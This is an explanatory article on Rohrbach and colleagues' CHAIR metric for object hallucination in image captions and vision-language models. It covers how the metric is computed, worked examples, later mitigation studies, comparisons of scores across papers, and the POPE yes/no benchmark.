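# Anna Rohrbach's CHAIR metric in research on hallucination by large vision-language models

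## What CHAIR measures and how it is computed

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, measures how often image captions name objects that are not in the image, so a lower score is better. Anna Rohrbach and Lisa Anne Hendricks (equal first authors), Kaylee Burns, Trevor Darrell and Kate Saenko introduced it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in 2018. They built it for the captioning models of the time, which wrote one short sentence per image. Since 2023 researchers have applied it to large vision-language models.

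A large vision-language model (LVLM), such as LLaVA or Qwen3-VL, is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can describe images or answer questions about them. According to *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), developers usually train the image encoder and the language model separately, connect them by training on pairs of images and texts, and then fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images.

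CHAIR measures object hallucination, which means naming an object that is not in the image. It does not count errors about objects that are in the image, such as giving the wrong colour, number or position. Such errors are common. *HALP* (2026), which sorts the mistakes of eight vision-language models by type, reports an average rate of 7.94% for object errors and 11.92% for attribute errors.

The objects that CHAIR can check come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public dataset of everyday photographs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) collected 328,000 images and chose 91 types of object that a four-year-old would easily recognise. Crowd workers marked which types appeared in each image and outlined each instance. These named outlines are the segmentation labels. The 2014 release has them for only 80 of the 91 types, because the team found some of the others too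 numerous, too rare or too ambiguous to outline. Images contain 3.5 types of object on average, and each has five captions written by people.

### Why similarity scores were not enough

In 2018 the usual way to grade a captioning model was to compare its captions with the human ones. CIDEr, a score devised by Ramakrishna Vedantam, C. Lawrence Zitnick and Devi Parikh, is a good example. The method in *CIDEr* (2014) breaks every caption into n-grams, which are runs of one or more words. An n-gram gets a high weight if it is frequent in the captions for this image and rare across the dataset. For n-grams of length n, the score of a machine caption c against m human captions s₁ to sₘ is the average cosine similarity of their weighted counts g:

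CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σⱼ cos( g(c), g(sⱼ) )

The final CIDEr score is a weighted sum over the different n-gram lengths. COCO's evaluation server uses a variant called CIDEr-D. According to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), by Xinlei Chen and colleagues, the variant adds clipping and a penalty based on caption length to make the score harder to game. CIDEr compares text only with other text, so the calculation does not use the image.

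Rohrbach and colleagues give an example in which a caption that mentions a missing object scores higher than a correct one on two similarity metrics, CIDEr and SPICE. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, the captioning model Neural Baby Talk produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," although there is no bench. Another model, TopDown, produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone." The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and the correct one scored 0.54. The wrong caption also scored higher on SPICE, while the correct one scored slightly higher on a third similarity metric, METEOR.

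All three scores penalise wrong words, but a caption with enough right words can still score well. The bench example fits a wider pattern. Across captions from three models, the correlation between a caption's CIDEr score and the absence of hallucination was between 0.185 and 0.258, so CIDEr is only a weak indicator of whether a caption hallucinates.

### From caption to score

CHAIR compares a list of the objects named in the caption with a list of the objects in the image, instead of comparing texts. The script that Rohrbach and colleagues released does this in five steps.

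1. It puts the caption in lower case, splits it into words and makes each word singular, so that "dogs" becomes "dog".
2. It checks each pair of neighbouring words against a list of compounds. "Hot dog" becomes a single item, and no dog enters the count. "Baby bird" becomes "bird", because "baby" alone would count as a person. "Train track" also becomes a single item, which belongs to no category, so it does not count as a train.
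3. It looks up each item in a list of synonyms and replaces it with the name of a COCO category. "Player", "bride" and "snowboarder" all become "person", "pew" becomes "bench", and "goat" becomes "sheep". It drops every word that is not on the list.
4. It builds the set of objects that are in the image. This set is the union of the segmentation labels and all the categories that steps 1 to 3 find in the human captions for that image.
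5. It marks as hallucinated every object mention whose category is not in that set.

CHAIR's official vocabulary consists of the 80 categories and their synonyms. Words are matched literally, which causes miscounts of its own, but the method is still in use. According to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), the benchmark Object HalBench still combines segmentation labels with human captions, converts words to the singular, and matches synonyms.

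Step 4 needs both sources because the segmentation labels alone would make some correct captions count as hallucinations. For example, in COCO's "dining table" category, annotators outlined only dining tables. People who write captions also use "table" for coffee tables and side tables, and the synonym list maps every "table" to "dining table". Suppose a model correctly describes a cat on a coffee table. With only the segmentation labels, the script would find no dining table in the image and count a hallucination. If one of the five human captions also mentions a table, the script adds the category to the set and doesn't count the model's table as a hallucination.

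Human captions alone would also be insufficient, since people rarely mention everything in a scene. A clock on the back wall may be missing from all five captions, in which case only the segmentation label can put it in the set.

Rohrbach and colleagues report that using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates. This follows from the method, because adding a source can only enlarge the set of permitted objects. More importantly, they claim that the extra hallucinations were mostly false alarms, but they support this with their own observation and the table example, without a count.

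From the marked mentions the script computes two numbers:

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

The "i" stands for instance and the "s" for sentence. The original formula for CHAIRs uses "sentences" where the one above uses "captions". In 2018 this made no difference, since a caption was one sentence. Li and colleagues use "captions" in their restatement for LVLMs, whose captions can be a paragraph long. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that CHAIRi can be read as the probability that an object named by the model is a hallucination. This holds only for objects in the official vocabulary.

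### A worked example

Suppose a test set has two images. The first shows only a person and a dog. A model gives it caption A, "A man and his dog sit on a bench beside a lamp". The second shows a person with a frisbee, and the model gives it caption B, "A player holds a frisbee".

| Caption | Word | COCO category | In the image? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | man | person | yes | correct |
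| A | dog | dog | yes | correct |
| A | bench | bench | no | hallucinated |
| A | lamp | none | no | ignored |
| B | player | person | yes | correct |
| B | frisbee | frisbee | yes | correct |

One of the five object mentions is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/5. One of the two captions contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIRs is 1/2. The lamp is absent from the image, as the bench is, but "lamp" is not in the official vocabulary, so CHAIR counts only one of the two invented objects in caption A.

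To compute CHAIRi, the script pools the mentions from all captions before dividing, which gives 1/5 here. Averaging the two captions' separate rates, 1/3 and 0, would give 1/6. The script also counts repeated mentions. If caption A mentioned the bench again, CHAIRi would rise to 2/6, but CHAIRs would stay at 1/2 because it counts each caption with a hallucination once, however many hallucinations the caption contains.

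### What the 2018 study found

Rohrbach and colleagues ran CHAIR on several captioning models, using a standard COCO test set. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions contained a hallucinated object. Neural Baby Talk, which builds its sentences around the output of an object detector, had the lowest rate. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) measured a CHAIRs of 50.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 57.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but on far longer captions, averaging about 118 and 402 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 2018 captions averaged nine words, and at that length Rohrbach and colleagues saw no obvious correlation between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate.

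Furniture made up 20% to 50% of all hallucinated objects. For nearly every model, the most frequently hallucinated object was the dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top". Hallucinated objects also tended to come late in the sentence, at the sixth word on average, so Rohrbach and her coauthors suspected that the preceding words had triggered them.

One result bore directly on how people trained captioning models. A popular technique, self-critical training, uses reinforcement learning to raise a model's CIDEr score. The paper compares five models with and without it:

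| Model | CHAIRs, standard training | CHAIRs, CIDEr training |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| FC | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Att2In | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| TopDown | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| TopDown-BB | 8.3 | 10.4 |

CIDEr rose for all five models, including the three whose hallucination rates also rose. TopDown's rate increased by more than half. "Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" suggests that CIDEr does not penalise hallucination enough, so a model can improve its score while inventing more objects. With only five models, and with FC's hallucination rate falling, the data support at most the claim that hallucination often rises with CIDEr. Still, the three models that got worse were the three that initially hallucinated least.

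Rohrbach and her colleagues also used two other models to investigate where each hallucinated object came from. An image classifier, given only the picture, estimated the probability that the object was there. A language model, given only the preceding words of the caption, ranked the likely next words, and the hallucinated word's "language consistency" score was one divided by its rank. In one example, a captioning model described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" in a picture with no fork. The image classifier had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top guess for the last word was "fork".

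To see whether this held more widely, they tested versions of TopDown with parts removed. In this setup, the full model had a CHAIRs of 10.8%. The rate was 14.2% without the attention mechanism, which lets a model weight different regions of the image, and 25.7% without the spatial detail of the image features. The versions that hallucinated more made errors that fitted the language model's guesses, while the versions that hallucinated less made errors that fitted the image classifier's. This is an association across five variants of a single design, but it is what one would expect if a model that gets little from the image falls back on which words usually go together.

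A hallucinated object can also affect the rest of the caption. A hallucinated cat, for instance, could lead the model to hallucinate a chair. Rohrbach and her coauthors made a version of TopDown that could not name absent COCO objects and compared its captions with the ordinary ones. The words following a hallucinated word differed 47.3% of the time.

### The human study

To test whether automatic caption metrics reflect human preferences, Rohrbach and colleagues took 500 test images and the captions that five models had written for each. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers per image scored every caption from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) according to their own preference, and the researchers averaged the three workers' scores. For each image, they computed the correlation between the human scores and an automatic metric across the five captions, then averaged the correlations over all 500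 images.

CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.282 with the human scores. Adding 1−CHAIRs, which is 1 for a caption with no hallucinated objects and 0 for any other caption, raised the correlation to 0.321. Adding 1−CHAIRi instead raised it to 0.322. The correlations for METEOR and SPICE improved by similar amounts.

The gain is small, but it appears in all six combinations and required only a plain sum, with no tuning of weights. So CHAIR picks up something that people care about and that the similarity scores miss. But the study gives no correlation for CHAIR on its own, and because the workers rated how much they liked a caption, their scores don't show whether the script was right about any particular object.

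CHAIR also does not penalize a caption for leaving objects out. Rohrbach and her coauthors chose this deliberately, arguing that captions are summaries and nobody expects a summary to list everything in the scene. They cite a video-description contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than specific detail, and a study of visually impaired people, who differed over whether they wanted coverage or correctness. A low CHAIR score does not assure those who want coverage that they will get it, since a model can score low by naming very little. In their discussion, the researchers recommend also investigating other measures of image relevance, including ones that account for important objects a caption has missed.

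## How researchers have used CHAIR since 2023

Researchers applied CHAIR to newer generations of models with little change to the method. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), Wenliang Dai and colleagues used it to test four families of captioning models (OSCAR, VinVL, BLIP and OFA), which had been pre-trained on between 6.5 and 129 million image-text pairs and then fine-tuned on COCO. Between 8.1% and 13.5% of the models' COCO captions contained a hallucinated object, so pre-training on that scale had not removed the problem.

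Dai and colleagues also applied the metric to NoCaps, a dataset with many kinds of object that COCO captions do not cover. NoCaps images carry labels from 600 classes, which the researchers merged into 139 broader categories. The base version of VinVL hallucinated in 10.0% of its captions on COCO and 21.2% on unfamiliar NoCaps images. After CIDEr training, the rates rose to 10.9% and 32.1%. The formula evidently works with any image set that has object labels and a matching word list, and later benchmarks made use of this.

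In 2023 Li and colleagues published CHAIR scores for LVLMs in the study that introduced POPE, a test made of yes/no questions about objects.

### The usual protocol

A typical evaluation now uses 500 images from COCO's 2014 validation set, val2014. The model gets each image with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." and may write up to 512 new tokens. The CHAIR script then scores the captions.

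The usual baseline is LLaVA-1.5-7B, an LVLM with about 7 billion parameters. Under this protocol its CHAIRs is near 50, and Wang and Lai found that its captions averaged 92 words. Researchers keep using this old model because so many earlier results exist for it.

### Scoring mitigation methods

Researchers most often use CHAIR to test a mitigation method by scoring a model's captions with and without it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, did this for two existing methods, VTI and Nullu. Both are steering methods, which shift a model's internal representations in a chosen direction while it writes. The researchers varied the strength of the shift and tracked CHAIRs and output length.

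Stronger steering with VTI lowered CHAIRs but also made captions progressively shorter. Zhang and colleagues traced the shortening to the token that ends a caption, which became more likely at every step. Part of VTI's improvement may therefore come from ending captions earlier, which CHAIR scores alone would not show. Nullu kept captions the same length or made them slightly longer, but it made rare words more frequent.

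### Labelling words for hallucination detectors

Researchers can also use CHAIR to label training data word by word. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), including Anna Rohrbach, did this in *HaloProbe*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained a detector that estimates the probability that each object an LVLM mentions is really in the image. They generated captions for 5,000 COCO images, labelled the object words with CHAIR, and used half of the images for training and half for testing.

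Zohrabi and colleagues first used the labels to compare words at the same position in LLaVA-1.5 captions. They found that the model mostly attended to the image at least as much when writing hallucinated words as when writing correct ones. This corrected a common assumption from earlier work, that models attend less to the image when they write a hallucinated object. Because of Simpson's paradox, the overall averages show less attention for hallucinated objects, which tend to come late in a caption, when attention to the image has fallen.

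Position is therefore a useful clue, but a detector could lean on it and learn little else. HaloProbe avoids this by splitting the work between two small networks:

- The main network uses the model's confidence and its attention to the image, measured separately in every layer and attention head. Its training data are balanced so that a word's position and the number of times the object has come up do not give away the answer. Its output is f.
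- The prior network uses only position and repetition, and trains on the data as they are. Its output is g.

The estimated probability that a word is correct combines the two:

p = f × g / ( f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g) )

Suppose that 90% of the objects at some early position are correct, so g is 0.9, but the main network gives a word there a low score, f = 0.2. Then p is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and the detector still accepts the word.

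On LLaVA-1.5, the detector matched CHAIR's labels 90.0% of the time, but calling every object correct would already match about 84%. A better measure is how often the detector rates a random correct mention above a random hallucinated one, which it did 93.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zohrabi and colleagues then used the detector to reduce hallucination on 500 other images. In one version, the language model GPT-5 edits the finished caption to remove the objects the detector flagged. In the other, the LVLM writes five candidate continuations of 20 tokens at a time, and the detector's scores determine which one to keep. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while beam search tracks several candidate texts at once.

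| LLaVA-1.5 captions | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.6 | 15.2 | 75.1 |
| Greedy decoding, then GPT-5 editing | 17.6 | 5.2 | 75.2 |
| Beam search | 52.0 | 15.6 | 74.6 |
| Beam search guided by the detector | 25.2 | 7.2 | 76.1 |

CHAIRs fell by two thirds with GPT-5 editing, while F1, which also penalises omissions, hardly changed. The method therefore did not lower CHAIRs simply by deleting objects wholesale. However, the evaluation is partly circular because CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final score. Although the training and test images differed, a detector can learn the CHAIR script's systematic mistakes along with its correct judgements, and then score better by repeating them.

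The paper also warns against sacrificing linguistic quality for better CHAIR scores. The team generated 500 LLaVA-1.5 captions with and without an intervention on the model's attention, a common type of mitigation. With the intervention, the average length of the longest repeated passage in a caption grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens. In one example, the model described a pan of food and then wrote "rice pilaf" dozens of times. CHAIR does not penalize this. Repeating a real object from the official vocabulary would even improve a caption's CHAIRi, because every correct repetition enlarges the denominator.

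### Choosing preferred answers for training

CHAIR can also serve as a training signal. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, introduced CHAIR-DPO, which fine-tunes an LVLM to prefer answers with a lower CHAIRi. Other projects had often paid for judgements from proprietary models such as GPT-4. CHAIR-DPO needs only the LVLM itself and an object detector:

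1. The LVLM writes two answers to the same question about an image.
2. The object detector lists the COCO objects it finds in the image. This list replaces the human annotations that CHAIR normally uses.
3. A script computes CHAIRi for both answers with the official synonyms. The answer with the lower score becomes the preferred one. If the scores are equal, the pair is dropped, which removes nearly 90% of the data and leaves about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.
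4. The LVLM trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is:

loss = −log σ( β × log[ π(w) / π₀(w) ] − β × log[ π(l) / π₀(l) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets the model drift further from the copy. Compagnoni and colleagues tried three values of β and also tested on AMBER, a benchmark with its own images whose Cover score is its version of object recall.

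| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO CHAIRs | COCO CHAIRi | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.6 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 51.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 48.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.3 | 16.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 47.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 46.6 |

A large drop on COCO is unsurprising, since the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures. The drop on AMBER is better evidence, because AMBER uses other images and another word list. But each reduction in hallucinations also lowered Cover somewhat, so the model was partly learning to name fewer objects. Using CHAIRi as a reward encourages this, since it does not penalise omissions. The object detector may add to the effect, because if it misses a small real object, an answer that mentions the object looks hallucinated and may become the rejected answer.

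### Benchmarks that borrow the formula

Object HalBench stays close to the original CHAIR. It uses a different subset of COCO validation images and reports both CHAIRs and CHAIRi, often under the names "response-level" and "mention-level" hallucination. According to Compagnoni and colleagues, its main change is using GPT-3.5 to identify the objects a response mentions, which is more reliable than word matching.

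Researchers have pushed scores on this benchmark very low. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* reports a response-level hallucination rate of 51.3% for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B and 4.0% after training with the paper's method. Rates that low leave little room to tell good methods apart on this model.

AMBER moves further from COCO. Its captioning part has 1,004 images with their own annotations and vocabulary, and the usual prompt is the shorter "Describe this image." Its score names can mislead because "CHAIR" corresponds to CHAIRi and "Hal" to CHAIRs. The same model can therefore have a CHAIR of 7.7 on AMBER and a CHAIRs of 50.0 on COCO, as LLaVA-1.5-7B does in Wang and Lai's tests.

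AMBER's main addition is Cover, which fills the gap that Rohrbach and colleagues left open in 2018. Wang and Lai's results for two unmodified models show why it matters:

| AMBER score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Hal | 36.0 | 60.1 |
| Cover | 51.7 | 74.5 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B are tied on CHAIR. Qwen3-VL-8B looks much worse on Hal, but it also mentions about three quarters of the annotated objects, compared with about half for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

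Many papers now report results on both AMBER and COCO. For example, *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) reports an average relative improvement of 10.65% on COCO and 7.19% on AMBER for a method that adjusts a model's attention after punctuation marks and words such as "and".

### How far scores can be compared across papers

Researchers often copy the scores of rival methods from earlier papers instead of running the methods again. This is reasonable only if the conditions match. The scores for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B offer a check, since they should all be the same. Wang and Lai collected several of them, including those from the papers on the mitigation methods PAI, CAS and REVERSE:

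| Source of the LLaVA-1.5-7B score | Decoding | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAI paper | not given | 46.2 | 13.8 |
| Wang and Lai, own images | greedy | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| REVERSE paper, shared image list | greedy | 50.0 | 15.4 |
| Wang and Lai, shared image list | greedy | 50.2 | 13.9 |
| Compagnoni and colleagues | not given | 50.6 | 13.9 |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | greedy | 51.6 | 15.2 |
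| Zohrabi and colleagues | nucleus sampling | 53.0 | 15.2 |
| Wang and Lai, own images | beam search | 53.8 | 14.4 |
| CAS paper | not given | 57.6 | 17.8 |

Most of these scores are close together, but the extremes are more than 11 points apart. Several things vary from paper to paper.

Most teams draw their own sample of 500 images. For a model that hallucinates in half its captions, the 95% margin of error is then about 4.4 percentage points either way, so small differences between papers could be due to chance. Some teams use a shared list of images that Zihao Yue and colleagues released. Wang and Lai's sample shares only seven images with that list.

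Even a shared list of images does not guarantee the same captions. When Wang and Lai scored the LLaVA captions that Yue's team had released, they got exactly the published scores of 50.0 for CHAIRs and 15.4 for CHAIRi. When they generated new captions for the same images, only 20 of the 500 matched word for word, and CHAIRi was 13.9. They attribute the difference to a newer version of the software that runs the model.

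**Decoding.** The decoding method has little effect on CHAIR scores for LLaVA-1.5 but can have a large effect for other models. In Zohrabi and colleagues' tests, the LVLM Shikra had a CHAIRs of 53.0 with greedy decoding and 44.2 with beam search, before any mitigation.

**Token limit.** Zohrabi et al. and Wang and Lai both allow up to 512 new tokens per caption. A lower limit would cut off many of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions but few of LLaVA-1.5-7B's, which are less than a third as long on average.

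Many mitigation methods have an adjustable strength, and stronger settings reduce hallucinations but increase omissions. PAI, which strengthens attention to the image, reached a CHAIRs of 42.4 at one setting in its own paper and 7.8 at a stronger one, but F1 fell from 76.9 to 62.6. Zohrabi and colleagues ran PAI themselves and got a CHAIRs of 34.5. A later table could list any of these three scores under the name "PAI".

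F1 scores are also hard to compare, because papers define F1 differently. For unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, Zohrabi and colleagues report 75.1 and Wang and Lai report 82.9. Metrics derived from CHAIR have similar problems. For LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with POVID, Compagnoni and colleagues report a response-level hallucination rate of 50.7% on Object HalBench, while *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* reports 31.6%.

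The largest discrepancy is for a newer model, Qwen3-VL. Zohrabi and colleagues report a CHAIRs of 24.8 for the unmodified model, and Wang and Lai report 57.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Both teams used 500 val2014 images, the same prompt, greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. Wang and Lai list both baselines in one table and compare only relative reductions, but neither team establishes why the baselines differ.

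Some possible explanations seem too weak to account for the gap of 33 points. The two teams' LLaVA scores are within two points of each other, so different images are unlikely to be the cause. Wang and Lai's score was still 46.0 after they excluded what they consider miscounts by the script. They shrank the images for Qwen to at most 262,144 pixels, while Zohrabi and colleagues give no image size. But a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a common size in COCO, has 307,200 pixels, so this limit would shrink it only slightly.

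Caption length is a better candidate explanation for the difference in CHAIRs. The two CHAIRi scores are fairly close, at 8.0 and 9.5, so each object mention was about equally likely to be wrong in both studies. If every mention had the same independent chance of being wrong, a CHAIRs of 24.8 would correspond to about three or four object mentions per caption, and 57.8 to about nine. Hallucinations are not independent, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests that Zohrabi and colleagues' captions named far fewer objects. They do not report the length of their Qwen captions, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

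The gap between the two unmodified models' scores is about as large as the effect of a mitigation method. At its strongest setting, Wang and Lai's method lowers Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 57.8 to 24.4, almost the same as the score of Zohrabi and colleagues' unmodified model.

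## Experiments on prompts, caption length and yes/no questions

In a more controlled comparison, Li and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt. They asked five LVLMs to describe COCO images, once with "Generate a short caption of the image" and once with "Provide a brief description of the given image". Each cell in the table gives the result for the first prompt, then the second.

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Average length |
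|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 32.7 → 62.7 | 10.5 → 18.8 | 64.3 → 90.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.4 → 76.8 | 14.8 → 30.2 | 35.8 → 98.5 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 15.0 → 36.2 | 11.1 → 18.2 | 11.6 → 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.5 → 31.5 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 24.7 → 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7 → 3.4 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 8.5 → 7.5 |

LLaVA's CHAIRs nearly doubled and mPLUG-Owl's tripled with the second prompt, though most people would take the two prompts as the same request. LLaVA had the worst CHAIRs with the first prompt and mPLUG-Owl with the second, and LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT swapped places on CHAIRi.

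The four models whose scores rose also wrote longer captions. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest captions and its CHAIRs score was only half of LLaVA's.

Li and colleagues took these results as evidence that CHAIR is unstable. But the metric may have been accurate with both prompts, since four of the models probably did invent more objects with the second one. Either way, a CHAIR score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

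### How POPE works

Li and colleagues proposed POPE as an alternative that needs no captions. It asks a model "Is there a/an [object] in the image?" and compares the answer with COCO's segmentation labels. The standard version has 500 images and six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways to choose the absent objects:

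- **Random sampling** draws them from all the COCO categories that are missing from the image.
- **Popular sampling** takes the missing categories that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- **Adversarial sampling** takes the missing categories that most often appear together with the objects in the image. If a photograph shows a laptop but no mouse, a question about a mouse is likely.

The popular and adversarial questions are about objects that LVLMs often hallucinate. For the four models Li and colleagues examined, the ten most frequent COCO objects made up 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in an average image.

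POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall for the yes answers. Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that get a yes.

| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | Share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89.29 | 83.45 | 78.45 | 55–69% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.86 | 72.21 | 71.37 | 55–67% |
| LLaVA | 68.65 | 67.72 | 66.98 | 95–99% |
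| mPLUG-Owl | 68.06 | 66.79 | 66.82 | 96–99% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.68 | 66.67 | 66.67 | about 100% |

InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 ranked first and second on POPE, as they had on CHAIR. The other three models answered yes to almost every question, so their POPE scores barely differed.

### Is POPE more stable than CHAIR?

Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four phrasings of the POPE question and four captioning prompts to show that POPE depends less on wording than CHAIR does. The standard deviation was 0.78 for POPE's F1 and 3.22 for CHAIRi.

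However, LLaVA was a poor choice for this test. A model that answers yes to every question has a recall of 1 and, since half the objects are absent, a precision of 0.5. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667, or 66.7%

LLaVA's four scores were 66.67, 66.83, 67.58 and 68.65, all within two points of this value. If a model answers yes for every object, rephrasing the question will not change its score much. The small standard deviation is therefore weak evidence of how stable POPE is for a model that can distinguish present objects from absent ones. InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 would have been a better test.

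Later versions of LLaVA don't have this problem. Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, extended POPE with questions about attributes such as colour and material, and the LLaVA model they tested said yes to between 58% and 68% of the object questions. They found similar results whether they asked their questions separately or one after another in a single chat. This is some evidence that results are stable when the context of a question changes, but it doesn't cover changes in wording.

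Other changes to the procedure matter much more. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which putting the question inside the image as text lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.0% to 55.0%. The model again answered yes to 99% of the questions. But the same change raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 80.2% to 84.3%.

Even the way a script reads the answer can change the score. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) studied a rule that compares the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" instead of reading the model's text. LLaVA-1.5-7B always began its answers with " Yes" or " No", which are different tokens because of the capital letter and leading space. On the adversarial questions, the rule misread 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as yes. For the same answers, F1 was 76.1 with this rule and 82.2 with one that included the tokens the model used.

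Jayakumar and Thilak also collected adversarial POPE F1 scores for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B from six papers, and these ranged from 73.5 to 82.1. None of the papers states how the model's answers were interpreted as yes or no, so the cause of the spread is unknown. Comparing POPE scores across papers clearly requires as much care as comparing CHAIR scores.

### Errors in the COCO labels

POPE also inherits the mistakes in COCO's labels. For *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein had two people check every POPE question against its image and agree on whether the object was present, absent or ambiguous.

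| Label in POPE | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" labels included a scooter labeled as a motorcycle in COCO and parsley labeled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels mostly involved hard-to-see objects, such as people behind glass. A typical ambiguous case is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place on average F1, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" relatively often, so the wrong "yes" labels had raised its score. But the top ten models had originally been within 1.3 points of each other, so small changes could reorder them.

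When models make few mistakes, label errors can account for most of their apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of these answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right and another 41 concerned ambiguous questions. The system had accepted these answers without further checking, so label errors may account for a smaller share of apparent mistakes in ordinary answers.

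CHAIR uses the same labels, so an object wrongly labeled as present can hide a hallucination, and a missing label can make a correct mention count as a hallucination. RePOPE's percentages do not apply directly to CHAIR, because the objects in POPE's questions are selected differently from those a model mentions in a caption.

### Do yes/no answers predict captions?

Li and colleagues checked whether a model's POPE answers agreed with its captions. MiniGPT-4 mentioned 1,034 objects in its captions and answered yes when asked about 961 of them (93%). InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects it had mentioned. The researchers concluded that POPE answers reflect what a model detects in an image.

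Wang and Lai asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B about the objects in their own captions, showing them the image but not the caption. Depending on the model and dataset, the models answered no for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated.

The two results can both be true, because Li and colleagues' 93% covers all mentioned objects and Wang and Lai's range covers only hallucinated ones. Suppose a model mentions 100 objects in its captions, 10 of them hallucinated. If it answers yes for all 90 real objects and 5 of the hallucinated ones, its answers agree with its captions 95% of the time, even though it answers no for half of the hallucinated objects.

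MiniGPT-4 could be an example. At its CHAIRi of 6.7% to 9.2%, roughly 70 to 95 of the 1,034 objects would be hallucinated, and it did not answer yes for 73 objects. MiniGPT-4 could therefore have rejected most of its hallucinations, or none of them, and still have a yes rate of 93%.

Two other studies found similar disagreements between captions and yes/no answers. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), models answered no when asked about roughly 10% of all the objects they had mentioned. The paper warns that yes/no tests may therefore understate how much a model hallucinates in captions. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that mentioned a clock in a caption but correctly said there was none when asked. The paper's explanation is that familiar word sequences influence a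 model less when it answers a specific question than when it writes freely.

A good POPE score therefore does not guarantee accurate captions. A model that correctly answers POPE's questions about absent objects may still mention such objects unprompted, which is the error CHAIR measures.

### Correcting for caption length

A longer caption gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each object mention has an independent probability p of being wrong, a caption with n mentions has no hallucinations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

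CHAIRs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each object mention independently has a 5% chance of being hallucinated, CHAIRs is about 10% for captions with two mentions and 40% for captions with ten, while the expected CHAIRi stays at 5%. A model can therefore get a much worse CHAIRs by naming more objects, even if it is no less reliable about each one.

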